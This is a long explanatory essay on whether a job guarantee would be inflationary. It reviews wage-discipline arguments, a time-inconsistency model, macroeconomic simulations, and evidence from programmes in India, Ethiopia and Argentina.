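expected cost of job loss = (chance that the job disappears + chance that the employer replaces the worker) × time out of ordinary work × (ordinary wage − income while out)

Suppose a worker earning $1,000 a week has a 10 percent chance of losing the job in a year and would then spend 26 weeks out of ordinary work. If unemployment benefit is $400 a week, the worker's expected loss is 0.10 × 26 × $600, or $1,560. If a job guarantee pays $600 a week instead, the expected loss falls to 0.10 × 26 × $400, or $1,040. If steady inflation requires the original $1,560, the time out of ordinary work has to rise to 39 weeks. The pool of people out of ordinary work then has to grow by half, for example from 5 to 7.5 for every 100 in ordinary jobs. On this reasoning,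 the NAIBER is higher than the NAIRU, and fewer people have ordinary jobs.

Mitchell and Wray (2005), in *In Defense of Employer of Last Resort*, answer that the critics overlook how the programme helps employers resist wage demands. A firm can more easily refuse a demand if it can recruit people who are already working in the programme and have a recent work record. They therefore expect the NAIBER to be lower than the NAIRU. Like Mosler, they expect any rise in private pay when the programme opens to happen only once. But they concede that indexing the programme wage to prices could push the NAIBER above the NAIRU.

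Kriesler and colleagues grant that employers might replace staff more readily if they could choose from programme workers. But programme workers would then also return to ordinary jobs sooner, so Kriesler and colleagues call the overall effect on the cost of job loss ambiguous. In a simple case, the two changes cancel out exactly. Suppose the chance of losing a job rises from 10 to 15 percent, while the pool stays at five people for every 100 in ordinary jobs. If everyone in the pool arrived by losing an ordinary job, the average stay must fall from 26 weeks to about 17, and the expected cost is still $1,040. (If many arrive from outside the labour force, the cancellation is no longer exact.)

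Making programme workers more employable therefore does little to restore the fear of losing a job. Mitchell and Wray's argument has to rest on employers' ability to refuse a pay rise when they can replace staff cheaply, even if those staff are not afraid. How cheaply they can do so depends on what the programme workers can do. Kriesler and colleagues doubt that programme workers would be much better placed than the unemployed to replace existing staff, because both groups lose the skills specific to their old firm, and employers may come to hold programme work against applicants.

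The available evidence is indirect. Watts and Mitchell cite an Australian study covering 1978 to 2013, which found that short-term unemployment restrained inflation more than total unemployment did. Underemployment, where people have jobs but want more hours, also restrained inflation independently. Both findings fit the idea that wages respond most to competition from people with recent experience of work. But the underemployed people in the study had ordinary jobs, and the short-term unemployed had recently left theirs. Employers might view someone who has spent three years in a public programme quite differently.

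Watts and Mitchell also argue that the critics describe the labour market of the 1940s. Union members fell from 51.6 percent of Australian employees in 1976 to 12.5 percent in 2022, and wages grew slowly after the pandemic even though unemployment was at its lowest in 50 years. These facts make a wage spiral less likely, but they do little to support the claim that a job guarantee stabilises prices. If wages hardly respond to such low unemployment, moving people between private firms and a public programme will probably not restrain wages much either.

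Their point about the size of the labour force is more useful. They report that when Australian employment rises by ten, unemployment falls by only six, because four of the new workers were not looking for a job before. A job guarantee would probably attract such people too, so the pool could grow from five to 7.5 without private firms having to lose 2.5 workers.

The two sides come closest on wage agreements. Kriesler and colleagues think a job guarantee may need a social bargain in which workers limit their wage claims in exchange for a say over pay and conditions. They point to Australia's Accord of the 1980s, which kept unemployment and inflation low, although employers invested less than the bargain required. Watts and Mitchell agree that a well-designed bargain would allow a smaller programme but deny that a job guarantee depends on one.

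### Would a government keep the pool large enough?

Even if programme workers restrain wages well, a government has to keep enough of them in the programme, which means raising taxes or cutting spending during booms. Mejia and Albrecht argue that politicians would be reluctant to do this, adapting an argument about central banks that the economists Kydland and Prescott set out in 1977 and Barro and Gordon developed in 1983. In that argument, a policymaker promises low inflation, and firms and workers set wages on that basis. The policymaker is then tempted to allow a little more demand than promised, since this improves employment and raises inflation only slightly. People see the temptation and expect higher inflation from the start.

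In Mejia and Albrecht's version, the government controls demand through taxes, and it dislikes both inflation and a large programme. The model uses these symbols:

- π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect.
- β is the buffer employment ratio and η is the NAIBER.
- k measures how far unexpected inflation lowers the ratio.
- ψ, between 0 and 1, measures how fully expected inflation cancels that effect.
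- p is the ratio that society wants, as a fraction of the NAIBER.
- a and b are the weights the government puts on the size of the programme and on inflation.

The ratio falls below the NAIBER when inflation is higher than people expected:

β = η − k(π − ψπᵉ)

The government wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = a(β − pη)² + bπ²

The first term grows as the programme moves away from the size that society wants, and the second as inflation moves away from zero. Mejia and Albrecht insert the first equation into the second and find the inflation rate that minimises the loss for given expectations. They then require those expectations to be correct, which gives their equation (9):

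π = akη(1 − p) ÷ [ak²(1 − ψ) + b]

Suppose the NAIBER is 8 percent but society would like a ratio of 4 percent, so p is 0.5. Let k also be 0.5, and let a, b and ψ all equal 1. The table shows three outcomes.

| Situation | Inflation | Buffer employment ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises zero inflation and delivers it | 0% | 8% | 16 |
| People expect zero, but the government allows inflation | 1.6% | 7.2% | 12.8 |
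| People expect inflation, and it occurs | 2% | 8% | 20 |

The government benefits from breaking its promise as long as people believe it. Once they stop, inflation settles at 2 percent and the programme is as large as it would have been without any inflation. Everyone would be better off if the government could commit to the policy in the first row.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that p is less than 1, meaning society wants a smaller programme than steady prices require. If p equals 1, equation (9) gives zero inflation. Mejia and Albrecht defend the assumption by arguing that programme work is less productive than ordinary work, and they quote Mitchell's own remark that a low ratio helps productivity. They add that unions would want a small pool because a large one weakens their bargaining position. This argument about unions fits poorly with Kriesler and colleagues' account,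 in which the programme strengthens workers, but Mitchell and Wray could hardly object to it.

Economists have challenged the same assumption in the central-bank version. Mejia and Albrecht report that Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, denied that central bankers aim for unemployment below the natural rate, and that Bennett McCallum argued they would not pursue a goal they knew they could not reach. Others have shown that some inflation bias can remain even when p equals 1, if policymakers face uncertainty and fear too much unemployment more than too little. Elected politicians who set taxes seem more likely than central bankers to give in to the temptation, so the assumption is plausible for a job guarantee, though nobody has measured p for one.

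Mejia and Albrecht conclude that inflation would be the same with or without the programme. This contradicts the claim that a job guarantee stabilises prices, but it does not support the view that a job guarantee causes inflation. Inflation arises in their model because the government cannot keep its promise, and that is also true of a government without a job guarantee.

Their conclusion that inflation would be exactly the same is also stronger than equation (9) allows. They reach it because the programme's share of the economy does not appear in the equation, but the share is missing because the government chooses it through taxes and the solution already accounts for that choice. A comparison with an economy that has no programme would have to replace the NAIBER with the NAIRU, and the public's dislike of programme jobs with its dislike of unemployment. If people mind programme jobs half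 as much as unemployment, a falls to 0.5 and inflation in the example falls from 2 to 1 percent. If the NAIBER is 50 percent higher than the NAIRU, as in the job-loss example, inflation rises from 2 to 3 percent. The dispute over wage discipline therefore affects this result too.

The model also provides little evidence on whether a job guarantee makes inflation steadier, because it assumes the government can immediately offset any burst of demand with a perfectly judged tax. Under that assumption, the programme's automatic hiring and firing adds nothing. Real governments take months to change taxes, and in those months the programme's spending would already be rising in a downturn or falling in a boom.

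Some supporters have proposed rules that would commit the government to act against inflation. Mitchell and Mosler's *Fiscal Policy and the Job Guarantee* (2002) proposes that the government tighten its budget whenever inflation exceeds an announced target. Fullwiler, Grey and Tankus suggested in 2019 that tax brackets could take a growing share of incomes that rise faster than an inflation target. Mejia and Albrecht reply that an announcement does not bind a parliament, and that automatic taxes would rise in an oil shock as well as in a boom, although higher taxes would make an oil shock worse. They would prefer the central bank to steer total spending in the economy along a fixed path.

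A government could also keep an independent central bank alongside the job guarantee. Mejia and Albrecht exclude this option because prominent supporters want interest rates at zero, but Mitchell's 1998 article allows higher interest rates to refill the pool. If the central bank cares four times as much about inflation as the government in the example, b rises to 4 and inflation falls to 0.5 percent. The central bank would then deserve most of the credit for low inflation, and the programme would contribute by employing people who lose their jobs when the bank raises rates.

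## What do simulations of whole economies find, and how much depends on the wage?

The effect of a job guarantee on prices depends partly on how well programme workers restrain wages. It also depends on how many private jobs their spending creates, how much rising private pay adds to firms' costs, and whether the central bank responds. Economists have estimated the combined effect with computer models of whole economies, and their results conflict.

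### A $15 job guarantee in the Fair model

The best-known simulation is in *Public Service Employment*, a report for the Levy Economics Institute by Wray, Dantas and colleagues (2018). They added a job guarantee to a model of the American economy that the economist Ray Fair developed in the 1970s. The model has 30 main equations, which Fair estimates from past data, and about 100 accounting identities that link them.

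The simulated programme pays $15 an hour for an average week of 32 hours. Benefits add 20 percent to labour costs, and materials add another 25 percent. The programme opens at the start of 2018 and reaches full strength a year later. Wray and colleagues used labour-force surveys to estimate that roughly 5 to 6 million unemployed people, 3 to 6 million part-time workers and 5 million people from outside the labour force would join. Because these numbers are uncertain, they simulated both a larger and a smaller programme.

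| Result | Larger programme | Smaller programme |
|---|---|---|
| Programme jobs at the peak | 15.4 million | 11.6 million |
| Extra private jobs at the peak | 4.2 million | 3.3 million |
| Extra output a year at full strength | $560 billion | $445 billion |
| Extra inflation at its peak in 2020 | 0.74 points | 0.63 points |
| Extra inflation at the end of 2027 | 0.09 points | 0.11 points |

The Fair model computed the extra private jobs created when programme workers spend their pay. It has one average private wage and no minimum wage, so Wray and colleagues had to assume how much the programme would raise private pay. They assumed that average private pay would rise by 20 percent of the gap between programme pay and minimum-wage pay, including benefits. The minimum wage averaged $8.43 an hour across the states. On their figures the gap is about $9.42, so average private pay rises by about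 $1.88 an hour.

Inflation fades in these results mainly because of Fair's price equation. Fullwiler (2005), in *Macroeconomic Stabilization Through an Employer of Last Resort*, explains that in this equation unemployment affects the level of prices, so a fall in unemployment raises inflation only for a time. Suppose a programme will eventually raise prices by 3 percent, and firms make half of the remaining increase each year. Prices then rise by an extra 1.5 percent in the first year, 0.75 percent in the second and 0.375 percent in the third.

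The simulation therefore could not have produced accelerating inflation, whatever the size of the programme. Fair made this choice because tests on American data rejected the NAIRU equation's pattern of ever-rising inflation. The Federal Reserve's FRB/US model imposes that pattern anyway. But Fair's data don't cover an economy with permanent full employment, and people may behave differently under a new policy, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976. Fullwiler accepts that a job guarantee could change some of the relationships in the model and that nobody can know by how much.

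Small amounts of extra inflation also add up. If the excess shrank by the same proportion each year between 2020 and 2027, prices would end about 2.6 percent higher than without the programme, or 3.3 percent higher if it fell in a straight line. The supporters' own simulation therefore contradicts the strict claim that hiring can bring full employment with no rise in prices, but it is consistent with the looser claim, which allows a one-time rise.

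These figures assume that the Federal Reserve ignores the programme. Wray and colleagues also ran the model with the Fed responding as it had in the past. Under the larger programme, the Fed raised its interest rate by up to 1 percentage point more than in the baseline. That reduced peak inflation by less than 0.2 percentage points, eliminated about 1.1 million of the extra private jobs and moved about 900,000 more people into the programme.

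### The same model through booms and slumps

The ten-year forecast contains no recession, so it provides little evidence on whether a job guarantee makes inflation steadier. Fullwiler's earlier simulations are more useful because they replay the shocks of 1985 to 2005, including two recessions and several jumps in oil prices. The programme wage starts at $3.81 an hour and rises by 2.5 percent a year to $6.25, compared with a federal minimum wage of $5.15 in 2005. The number of programme workers equals the number of unemployed people, and interest rates follow their historical path.

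Simulated inflation rises to at most 0.44 percentage points above the actual rate while the programme is starting up, then returns to it. When the programme grows during the two recessions, inflation is up to 0.10 points above the actual rate in one and 0.13 in the other. During the 1990s boom, about 3.5 million people leave the programme and inflation is slightly below the actual rate. People who argue that a job guarantee stabilises inflation predict this pattern, but effects this small would be hard to detect in real data.

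Fullwiler also ran the model through 100 five-year periods with shocks drawn at random from the past half-century. He compared the job guarantee with rules that automatically adjust a sales tax, payments to households or interest rates. When interest rates did not respond, only the job guarantee steadied both the level and the growth of output. Inflation varied about as much under it as under the tax and payment rules. With the job guarantee and the central bank both acting, inflation varied about as much as with the central bank alone.

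### A model in which wages respond to employment

Sawyer and Passarella (2021), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Fiscal and Monetary Policies*, reached a less favourable result. Their model is stock-flow consistent, which means that every payment leaves one account and enters another, so debts and savings always add up. It includes richer and poorer households, firms, banks, a central bank, a government and foreign trade. Its basic wage equation is:

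wage = last year's wage × expected rise in prices × [1 − ω × (unemployment rate − non-inflationary rate)]

Here ω measures how strongly wages respond to unemployment, and the expected rise in prices is written as a factor, such as 1.02 for a 2 percent rise. Firms set prices 16.3 percent above their labour cost per unit.

Sawyer and Passarella simulated a job guarantee and conventional government spending, each with a budget of 1.5 percent of GDP. The job guarantee raised employment more and gave workers below management level a larger share of income, but it also raised inflation more and output less. They present these results as a ranking of policies rather than a forecast for any country.

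They describe the higher inflation as a side effect of the programme's success in creating jobs. When more people have work, wages rise, firms pass on the cost, and the higher prices discourage consumption and investment. They also report that in a 2014 model by Antoine Godin, with three industries and no foreign trade, the job guarantee was instead less inflationary than ordinary spending, although ordinary spending again did more for growth.

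### Competition for workers

The Levy simulation starts with unemployment of only about 4 percent, yet private firms still find 4.2 million extra workers. *A theory of countercyclical government multiplier* (Michaillat, 2014) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, workers and employers have to search for each other. When the government advertises a job, private firms find it harder and more expensive to fill theirs, so some hire fewer people.

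This effect is weaker when more people are looking for work. When unemployment is low, even a few public vacancies make competition for applicants much fiercer. According to *A Theory of Countercyclical Government Multiplier*, public hiring adds little competition and crowds out few private jobs when demand for labour is weak and unemployment is high. Each public hire raises total employment twice as much at 8 percent unemployment as at 5 percent. For example, if 100 public hires led firms to cut 60 jobs at 5 percent unemployment, a net gain of 40, the same hires would lead firms to cut only 20 at 8 percent, a net gain of 80.

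This result supports a job guarantee in a slump more than it supports ordinary public hiring in a boom. A job guarantee also hires people firms have passed over, so it may compete less for applicants than the public employer in Michaillat's model does. That advantage shrinks if the programme pays more than many private jobs, because it then attracts people who already work for firms.

### How many private workers would the wage reach?

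Proposals differ widely on pay. *A counter inflationary job guarantee for the UK* (2026) suggests £15 an hour. An American plan by the economists Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton starts at $11.83 an hour and averages $16.25, with benefits worth another 30 percent. Private employers would have to match the guaranteed wage, offer something else workers value, or lose staff.

In *The Economics of a Job Guarantee*, an article for the Niskanen Center think tank, Dolan (2019) argues that the Levy team underestimated how many people would leave their jobs for the programme. The team expected no more than 160,000 minimum-wage workers to switch, but a 2015 study estimated that more than 65 million American workers, or 42 percent of the labour force, earned less than $15 an hour.

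The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 160,000 are all full-time workers, and the Levy estimate also includes up to 6.2 million part-time workers who would join for longer hours, better benefits or both. But Wray and colleagues' calculation of the 160,000 supports Dolan's point. They counted only the 640,000 full-time workers paid at or below the federal minimum of $7.25 and assumed that a quarter of them would lose their jobs and join the programme. They expected no full-time worker earning between $7.25 and $15 to join, so employers would have to give all of these workers a raise.

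Both Levy and its critics cite minimum-wage studies, most of which find that increases eliminate few jobs. Dolan replies that past increases were small compared with firms' total costs, while $15 is more than double the federal minimum. He adds that local governments and charities cannot simply charge customers more. State and local governments employ about 20 million people, and non-profits another 14 million. A school that pays an assistant $11 an hour would have to find more tax money or lose the assistant to a programme job at $15.

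Wray (2018), in *A Consensus Strategy for a Universal Job Guarantee Program*, had already answered critics who made similar arguments. He wrote that raising private pay is the purpose of the programme, and that most firms could afford it because their competitors would face the same increase and customers would have more to spend. The wage would also rise to $15 in steps over four years. He noted that the federal minimum wage rose by 40.8 percent between 2007 and 2009, but a rise from $7.25 to $15 is a 107 percent increase, more than two and a half times as large.

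Wray adds that a higher wage cannot leave anyone unemployed, because people who lose private jobs can join the programme. But a higher wage still tends to raise prices, because firms that match it have higher costs and firms that lose staff produce less.

### From a higher wage floor to higher prices

A hypothetical workforce of 100 people shows how much the job guarantee's wage matters. Ten earn $12 an hour, 20 earn $17, 20 earn $22, 25 earn $30 and 25 earn $55, for an average of $30.25.

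A programme wage of $15 raises the pay of the ten lowest-paid people by $3 each. If employers also give the people on $17 an extra dollar to preserve some of their lead, average pay rises by 1.7 percent. A programme wage of $25 raises the pay of 50 people by between $3 and $13 each. If those on $30 also get an extra dollar, average pay rises by 12.4 percent. Raising the programme wage by two-thirds, from $15 to $25, therefore makes its effect on average pay more than seven times as large.

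The effect on prices follows from:

rise in prices = rise in average pay × labour's share of the price × share of the cost that firms pass on

If labour makes up 60 percent of the price and firms pass on the whole cost, prices rise by 1.0 percent with the $15 wage and by 7.4 percent with the $25 wage. If firms instead absorb half of the cost through lower profits or higher productivity, the $25 wage raises prices by 3.7 percent.

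The table applies the simulations' pass-through rules to the same workforce. Fullwiler adapted one rule from the Fed's FRB/US model, in which a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raises average pay by about 0.2 percent. For his own simulations, he assumed a much stronger effect, with one-third of any increase in the wage floor passing into average pay.

| Method | Average pay, $15 wage | Average pay, $25 wage | Prices, $15 wage | Prices, $25 wage |
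|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the workers affected | +1.7% | +12.4% | +1.0% | +7.4% |
| Formula adapted from FRB/US | +0.5% | +1.7% | +0.3% | +1.0% |
| 20 percent of the increase (Wray and colleagues) | +2.0% | +8.6% | +1.2% | +5.2% |
| One-third of the increase (Fullwiler) | +3.3% | +14.3% | +2.0% | +8.6% |

The 20 percent rule slightly overstates the effect of the $15 wage on this workforce and understates the effect of the $25 wage by almost a third. No fixed percentage can be right at every wage, because a higher wage floor raises pay for more people. The FRB/US formula is even less suitable for large increases, because it is based on decades when few workers earned the minimum wage. A simulation of a $15 programme therefore does not reliably predict the effects of a $25 one.

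These increases happen only once if the programme wage then stays fixed. A government could also phase in the $25 wage over five years, which would add about 1.4 points to inflation each year instead of raising prices by 7.4 percent at once. But the example assumes that every firm matches the wage. If the ten lowest-paid people join the programme instead, private firms lose about 4 percent of their output (assuming that pay reflects what people produce), while the ten have more to spend.

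Wray's article quotes a similar calculation for the United States that the economist Dean Baker made in 2018. About 50 million workers received an average of $4 an hour less than the Levy package of pay and benefits, so matching it would cost private employers about $350 billion a year. Another 20 million workers just above that level might gain $2 an hour, which would bring the total to $420 billion, or 2.1 percent of GDP. Baker took 2.1 percent as a first approximation of the rise in the price level, before allowing for lower profits and higher productivity.

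Wray objected that inflation in the Levy simulation peaks at only 0.74 points above the baseline, but that figure is the extra inflation in a single year, while Baker's is the total rise in prices. The Levy simulation implies a total rise of about 3 percent by 2027, which is more than Baker's estimate.

Wray also argued that the extra $560 billion of output would more than cover the higher pay. That output comes to $11,200 for each of the 50 million workers. But national accounts value free public services at what they cost to provide, and the wages of 15 million programme workers come to about $375 billion a year. If the $560 billion includes those services, most of the extra output would be free services, which private workers cannot spend their raises on.

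Baker worried more that better-paid workers, such as doctors and lawyers, would use their bargaining power to demand raises when restaurant meals and haircuts became more expensive. In the invented workforce, if the 25 people on $55 win a raise that fully offsets the 7.4 percent increase in prices, firms' labour costs go up again and prices rise by about another 1.8 percent. Wray denied that a spiral could develop, because the programme wage would not follow prices. A fixed wage does prevent the programme from adding to each new round of increases, but private workers can still push up each other's pay, as Tcherneva's price equation allows, and the programme wage would then buy less every year. Wray would raise taxes if inflation became a problem.

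### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement between the simulations comes from what each team held equal. Sawyer and Passarella compared a job guarantee with government spending on goods at the same budget, but supporters claim that a job guarantee raises prices less for the same gain in employment. In their model, programme workers earn about 60 percent of the private wage, and the government pays no mark-up on their labour. A budget of 1.5 percent of GDP pays for programme jobs equal to about 2.9 percent of private employment, while spending the same amount on goods requires only about 1.5 percent more private workers. The job guarantee may have caused more inflation simply because it put more people to work.

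Sawyer and Passarella also ran a version in which the government spends whatever full employment requires. They report that it confirms their findings, but the results they describe for it are about unemployment and public finances, not prices. Their model is therefore largely untested on the claim that hiring raises prices less than purchases do.

The two policies were also financed differently. The government created money to pay for the job guarantee and sold bonds to pay for conventional spending. Sawyer and Passarella say conventional spending raised output more partly because bondholders received interest and spent some of it. This part of the advantage comes from the bonds, which could also finance a job guarantee.

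Modellers must also choose whether to count programme workers as unemployed in their wage and price equations. Fullwiler does, so in the price equation a person in the programme restrains prices exactly as much as a person without a job. He therefore assumes an answer to the question that Mitchell and Wray dispute with their critics, instead of testing it. He partly compensates by letting average pay rise with output. Sawyer and Passarella tried both approaches, and in their model the programme raises wages by lowering unemployment only if its workers count as employed.

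Even then, the listed coefficients make this effect weak. A fall in unemployment from 5 percent to zero adds at most about 0.05 percentage points to annual wage growth. The wage floor has a larger effect, because the programme raises the minimum wage from 35 percent of skilled pay to nearly 60 percent. This increases the average wage by about three-quarters of a percent, even though only 3 percent of employees in the model earn the minimum. If 42 percent of workers earned less than the programme wage, as Dolan's figure suggests for a $15 programme, inflation in the model would probably be much higher.

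The models also treat the programme wage differently after the first year. Wray and colleagues keep it at $15 for ten years. With baseline inflation of 1.9 percent a year, it would by the end buy only what $12.43 bought at the start. A falling real wage helps to hold down private pay and the cost of the programme, but might be hard for a government to defend. Sawyer and Passarella instead set the programme wage as a share of the previous year's private wage. It therefore follows private pay upwards and cannot act as the fixed anchor that Mosler and Mitchell describe.

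None of these simulations can show whether a job guarantee would start a lasting inflationary spiral, because their results on this point follow from assumptions about wages or prices. Fair's price equation rules out such a spiral. In Sawyer and Passarella's simulations, half of each year's skilled wage depends on a fixed normal wage, which keeps pulling pay back towards that level. Ohtake's model holds the wage fixed. A model with the NAIRU equation would produce accelerating inflation if programme workers counted as employed and unemployment fell below the threshold, but that result would also follow from an assumption.

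Foreign trade could matter more outside the United States. Sawyer and Passarella assume that a trade deficit does not weaken the currency. Carnevali and Deleidi, in *The trade-off between inflation and unemployment in an ‘MMT world’*, drop this assumption and model a smaller, more open economy with a floating exchange rate. They dispute the claim that a job guarantee could bring such an economy to full employment without raising inflation. When programme workers spend part of their pay on imports, the currency can fall, and imported food and fuel then cost everyone more, even if no private employer has raised wages.

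## What happened to wages and prices where governments hired the unemployed?

The simulations disagree partly because they use different assumptions about how private pay responds to a public job offer. Real programmes provide evidence on that response, although no government has yet offered everyone a permanent job at a set wage. The best studies come from poorer countries, where researchers could compare places that got a programme early with similar places that got it later. Most of these studies cover wages and employment, but few cover prices.

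### India's rural guarantee

India has come closest to a standing offer of work. Its National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 promised every rural household up to 100 days a year of unskilled manual work at a minimum wage that varied by state. Any adult could apply, whatever the family's income. The government opened the scheme in about 200 of the poorest districts in 2006 and extended it to the rest of rural India by 2008. In busy years, more than 50 million households took part.

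*Labor Market Effects of Social Programs* (Imbert and Papp, 2015) compares trends in districts that got the scheme early with trends in those that got it later. It finds that public hiring crowded out private work and raised private wages. The higher wages substantially helped poor households, including those whose members never worked for the scheme.

Zimmermann (2012) compared only districts just above and just below the cut-off in the poverty ranking that determined when each district entered the scheme. These districts were alike in most respects except the starting date. Private wages rose substantially for women, mainly during the busiest part of the farming year, but not for men. Unlike Imbert and Papp, Zimmermann found little sign of lost private jobs. Both studies were designed to measure wages and employment, not prices.

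A later experiment helps explain why private employment need not fall. In *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2017) studied a reform in Andhra Pradesh, where officials began paying workers through biometric cards. Sub-districts received the cards in random order. The comparison areas also had the job scheme but ran it less well, so the experiment compares a guarantee that works properly with one that often doesn't.

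The reform raised the earnings of participating households by 14 percent. Only about 2 percentage points of that came from the scheme itself, and the other 12 came from increases in private wages and private employment.

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute this mainly to landowners' power over wages. Suppose a farmer employs ten labourers at 100 rupees a day and would have to offer 110 to attract an eleventh. All eleven would then expect 110, so the extra worker adds 210 rupees to the daily wage bill. If that worker would produce only 150 rupees' worth of grain, the farmer stops at ten. Now suppose the public scheme starts paying 110. The farmer has to match it to keep the first ten, so the eleventh costs only 110 and is worth hiring. Wages and employment both rise, and the farmer's profit falls by 60 rupees a day. Consistent with this, the researchers found that returns to land fell and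 that employment grew more in villages where a few people owned most of the land.

In that situation, employers cover higher pay out of profits rather than by raising prices. The measured wage gains were real, meaning that wages rose faster than prices, so prices may have risen, but not by enough to cancel the gains. Farmers also sell much of their grain in markets that extend well beyond one sub-district, so those who pay higher wages than their neighbours cannot charge much more for their grain. That limit would weaken if wages rose across the whole country at once.

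For a rich country, the Indian results are most useful for understanding low-paid work in places with few employers, such as a town that depends on one warehouse, and much less useful for understanding office work in a large city. The Indian programme also offered only manual labour for part of the year, which few people with a steady job would want.

### The law that replaced it

The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act (VB-G RAM G) replaced the 2005 Act on 1 July 2026, after President Droupadi Murmu approved it in December 2025. It raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days a year for each rural household. The news agency IANS reported in *VB-G RAM G Act* (2026) that workers are to earn at least 300 rupees a day, and that the average programme wage rose by about 10 percent to 327.4 rupees. In some states, including Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, wages rose by 15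 to 25 percent.

Two other changes matter more for the argument about prices. Under the old law, central funding followed the number of people who asked for work. The new law gives each state an allocation instead, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. States must also pay 40 percent of the cost, as The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA* explains. In Mitchell's terms, India has moved from a price rule towards a quantity rule. If a state's money runs out, some applicants may not get the 125 days of work they were promised.

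The government can also suspend the work for 60 days during peak farming periods, according to India Today's *President Murmu gives nod to VB-G RAM G Bill*. Zimmermann found the wage increases concentrated in the main farming season, so a pause at that time would probably shrink them. It would help farmers keep their costs down, but labourers would lose their alternative to farm work when employers need them most. Estimates made under the old law may therefore overstate the scheme's current effect on wages.

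### Higher wages in Addis Ababa

Ethiopia's Urban Productive Safety Net Program opened in eleven cities in 2017. *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (Franklin, Imbert and colleagues, 2023) studied it in the capital, Addis Ababa, a city of about 5.2 million people. At full size, the program enrolled 18 percent of the city's households and employed nearly 4 percent of all adults. Local committees tried to choose the poorest households among those who had lived in the neighbourhood for at least six months. A household could work up to 60 days a year for each working-age member, to a maximum of 240 days, and had to leave after three years. Most participants swept streets, cleared drains, collected rubbish or planted trees.

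The programme paid 60 birr, or about $2, for a day of four to five hours. That came to 12 birr an hour, compared with the 8.4 birr that people in the same households earned in private work. Fewer than 3 percent of households turned the offer down.

The city held a public lottery among 90 of its poorer neighbourhoods to choose 35 that would start the programme in the first year. The other 55 started in the second. Franklin and colleagues interviewed 6,096 poor households before the programme began and again a year later.

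In the neighbourhoods that started first, private work fell by almost exactly as much as public work grew. If 48 hours a week is counted as full time, the programme took up 4.6 percent of adults' available hours. Private work dropped from 36.6 to 31.9 percent of those hours, a fall of 12.8 percent. More people had some kind of job than before, but total hours worked did not change.

The programme crowded out so much private work because only about 4.5 percent of the adults surveyed were actively looking for a job. Franklin and colleagues report that 43 percent of those who joined already had work and another 27 percent were looking after a home. The generous wage and short working day attracted them.

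Private employers then had to pay more for the workers who remained. In a simple comparison, wages were 9.3 percent higher among residents of neighbourhoods with the programme. This understates the effect, because 55 percent of workers commuted to a different neighbourhood, so employers in places without the programme also lost staff and raised pay. Franklin and colleagues therefore looked at wages by where people worked rather than where they lived. They calculated the share of each neighbourhood's workers who came from places with the programme, and found that wages rose with that share.

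| Where people work | Workers who come from neighbourhoods with the programme | Estimated rise in private wages |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods without the programme | 16% | 3% |
| Neighbourhoods with the programme | 77% | 14% |
| Any neighbourhood, once the programme covers the city | 100% | 18.6% |

The last figure is large but imprecise. Its standard error is 7.4 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 33 percent. It also covers only the pay of poor households, not of the whole city.

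Wages rose by an estimated 23 percent for workers who had not finished high school and by about 6 percent for those who had, though the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gap between the two groups is also within the margin of error, so it is weak support for Sawyer's objection that a programme wage directly affects only the price of unskilled labour.

### Prices in Addis Ababa

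Unlike most researchers in this field, Franklin and colleagues also tested for an effect on prices. They used the records behind Ethiopia's official consumer price index, which cover 615 products in 12 markets across the city, to check whether prices were higher in markets more exposed to the programme. They found no evidence of an increase, though the central estimate for all products was a rise of 1 percent in a fully exposed market.

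With only 12 markets, though, the standard error was about 31 percentage points. A rough calculation suggests that higher wages would have raised prices by about 1.4 percent, and Franklin and colleagues could not have detected an increase of that size, or one ten times larger. The survey covered roughly the poorest 28 percent of households, whose workers earned a little under half the city's average wage, so they received perhaps an eighth of all wages. If pay rose by 18.6 percent for these workers alone, average pay across the city would rise by about 2.3 percent. Prices would then rise by 1.4 percent if labour made up 60 percent of the price and firms passed on the whole cost.

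The participants' own spending also probably put little pressure on prices. Eligible households received about 1,000 birr a month from the programme and lost about 400 in private earnings, but they spent no more than similar households elsewhere. They saved the difference, which roughly doubled their savings. People who know a job will end within three years have good reason to save. Under a permanent guarantee they would probably spend more, and demand for goods would rise more than it did in Addis Ababa.

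The experiment is therefore good evidence that well-paid public jobs can raise private wages, but poor evidence about inflation. Franklin told the American Economic Association that such programmes may reduce unemployment or raise wages depending on the local labour market. In Addis Ababa, where there were few jobseekers, wages rose. A rich country could see a smaller effect on wages if it set the programme wage below most private pay, or if it had many more people out of work at the start.

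### Argentina after the 2001 crisis

Argentina started its programme under the opposite conditions, with more than a fifth of the labour force unemployed in May 2002. Its Plan Jefes y Jefas de Hogar Desocupados paid 150 pesos a month for at least 20 hours of work a week, mostly on community projects. Applicants had to be unemployed heads of household with a child under 18 or a disabled dependant. About 2 million people were taking part within a year, but the government had closed enrolment soon after the programme opened, so people who lost their jobs later could not join.

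Consumer prices in Argentina rose by 41 percent in 2002, mainly because the peso fell. The government had held the peso at one to the dollar until January. When it stopped, the peso lost more than two-thirds of its value within months, and everything Argentines imported or could sell abroad became more expensive. Monthly inflation peaked at about 10 percent in April, before the programme's first participants had received any pay. By the last quarter of the year, when the programme was near its full size, prices were rising by less than half a percent a month.

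Supporters can't credit the programme with much of that calm either. With so many people out of work and so many firms short of customers, inflation would probably have slowed anyway once the peso stopped falling. The later years are somewhat more informative. The programme wage stayed at 150 pesos, as advocates of a fixed wage recommend, yet during the strong recovery inflation rose from about 4 percent in 2003 to 6 percent in 2004 and 12 percent in 2005. By the end of 2005, 150 pesos bought only what 121 had bought three years earlier. But people who lost a job after 2002 could not join, so the pool of programme workers could not refill as the theory requires.

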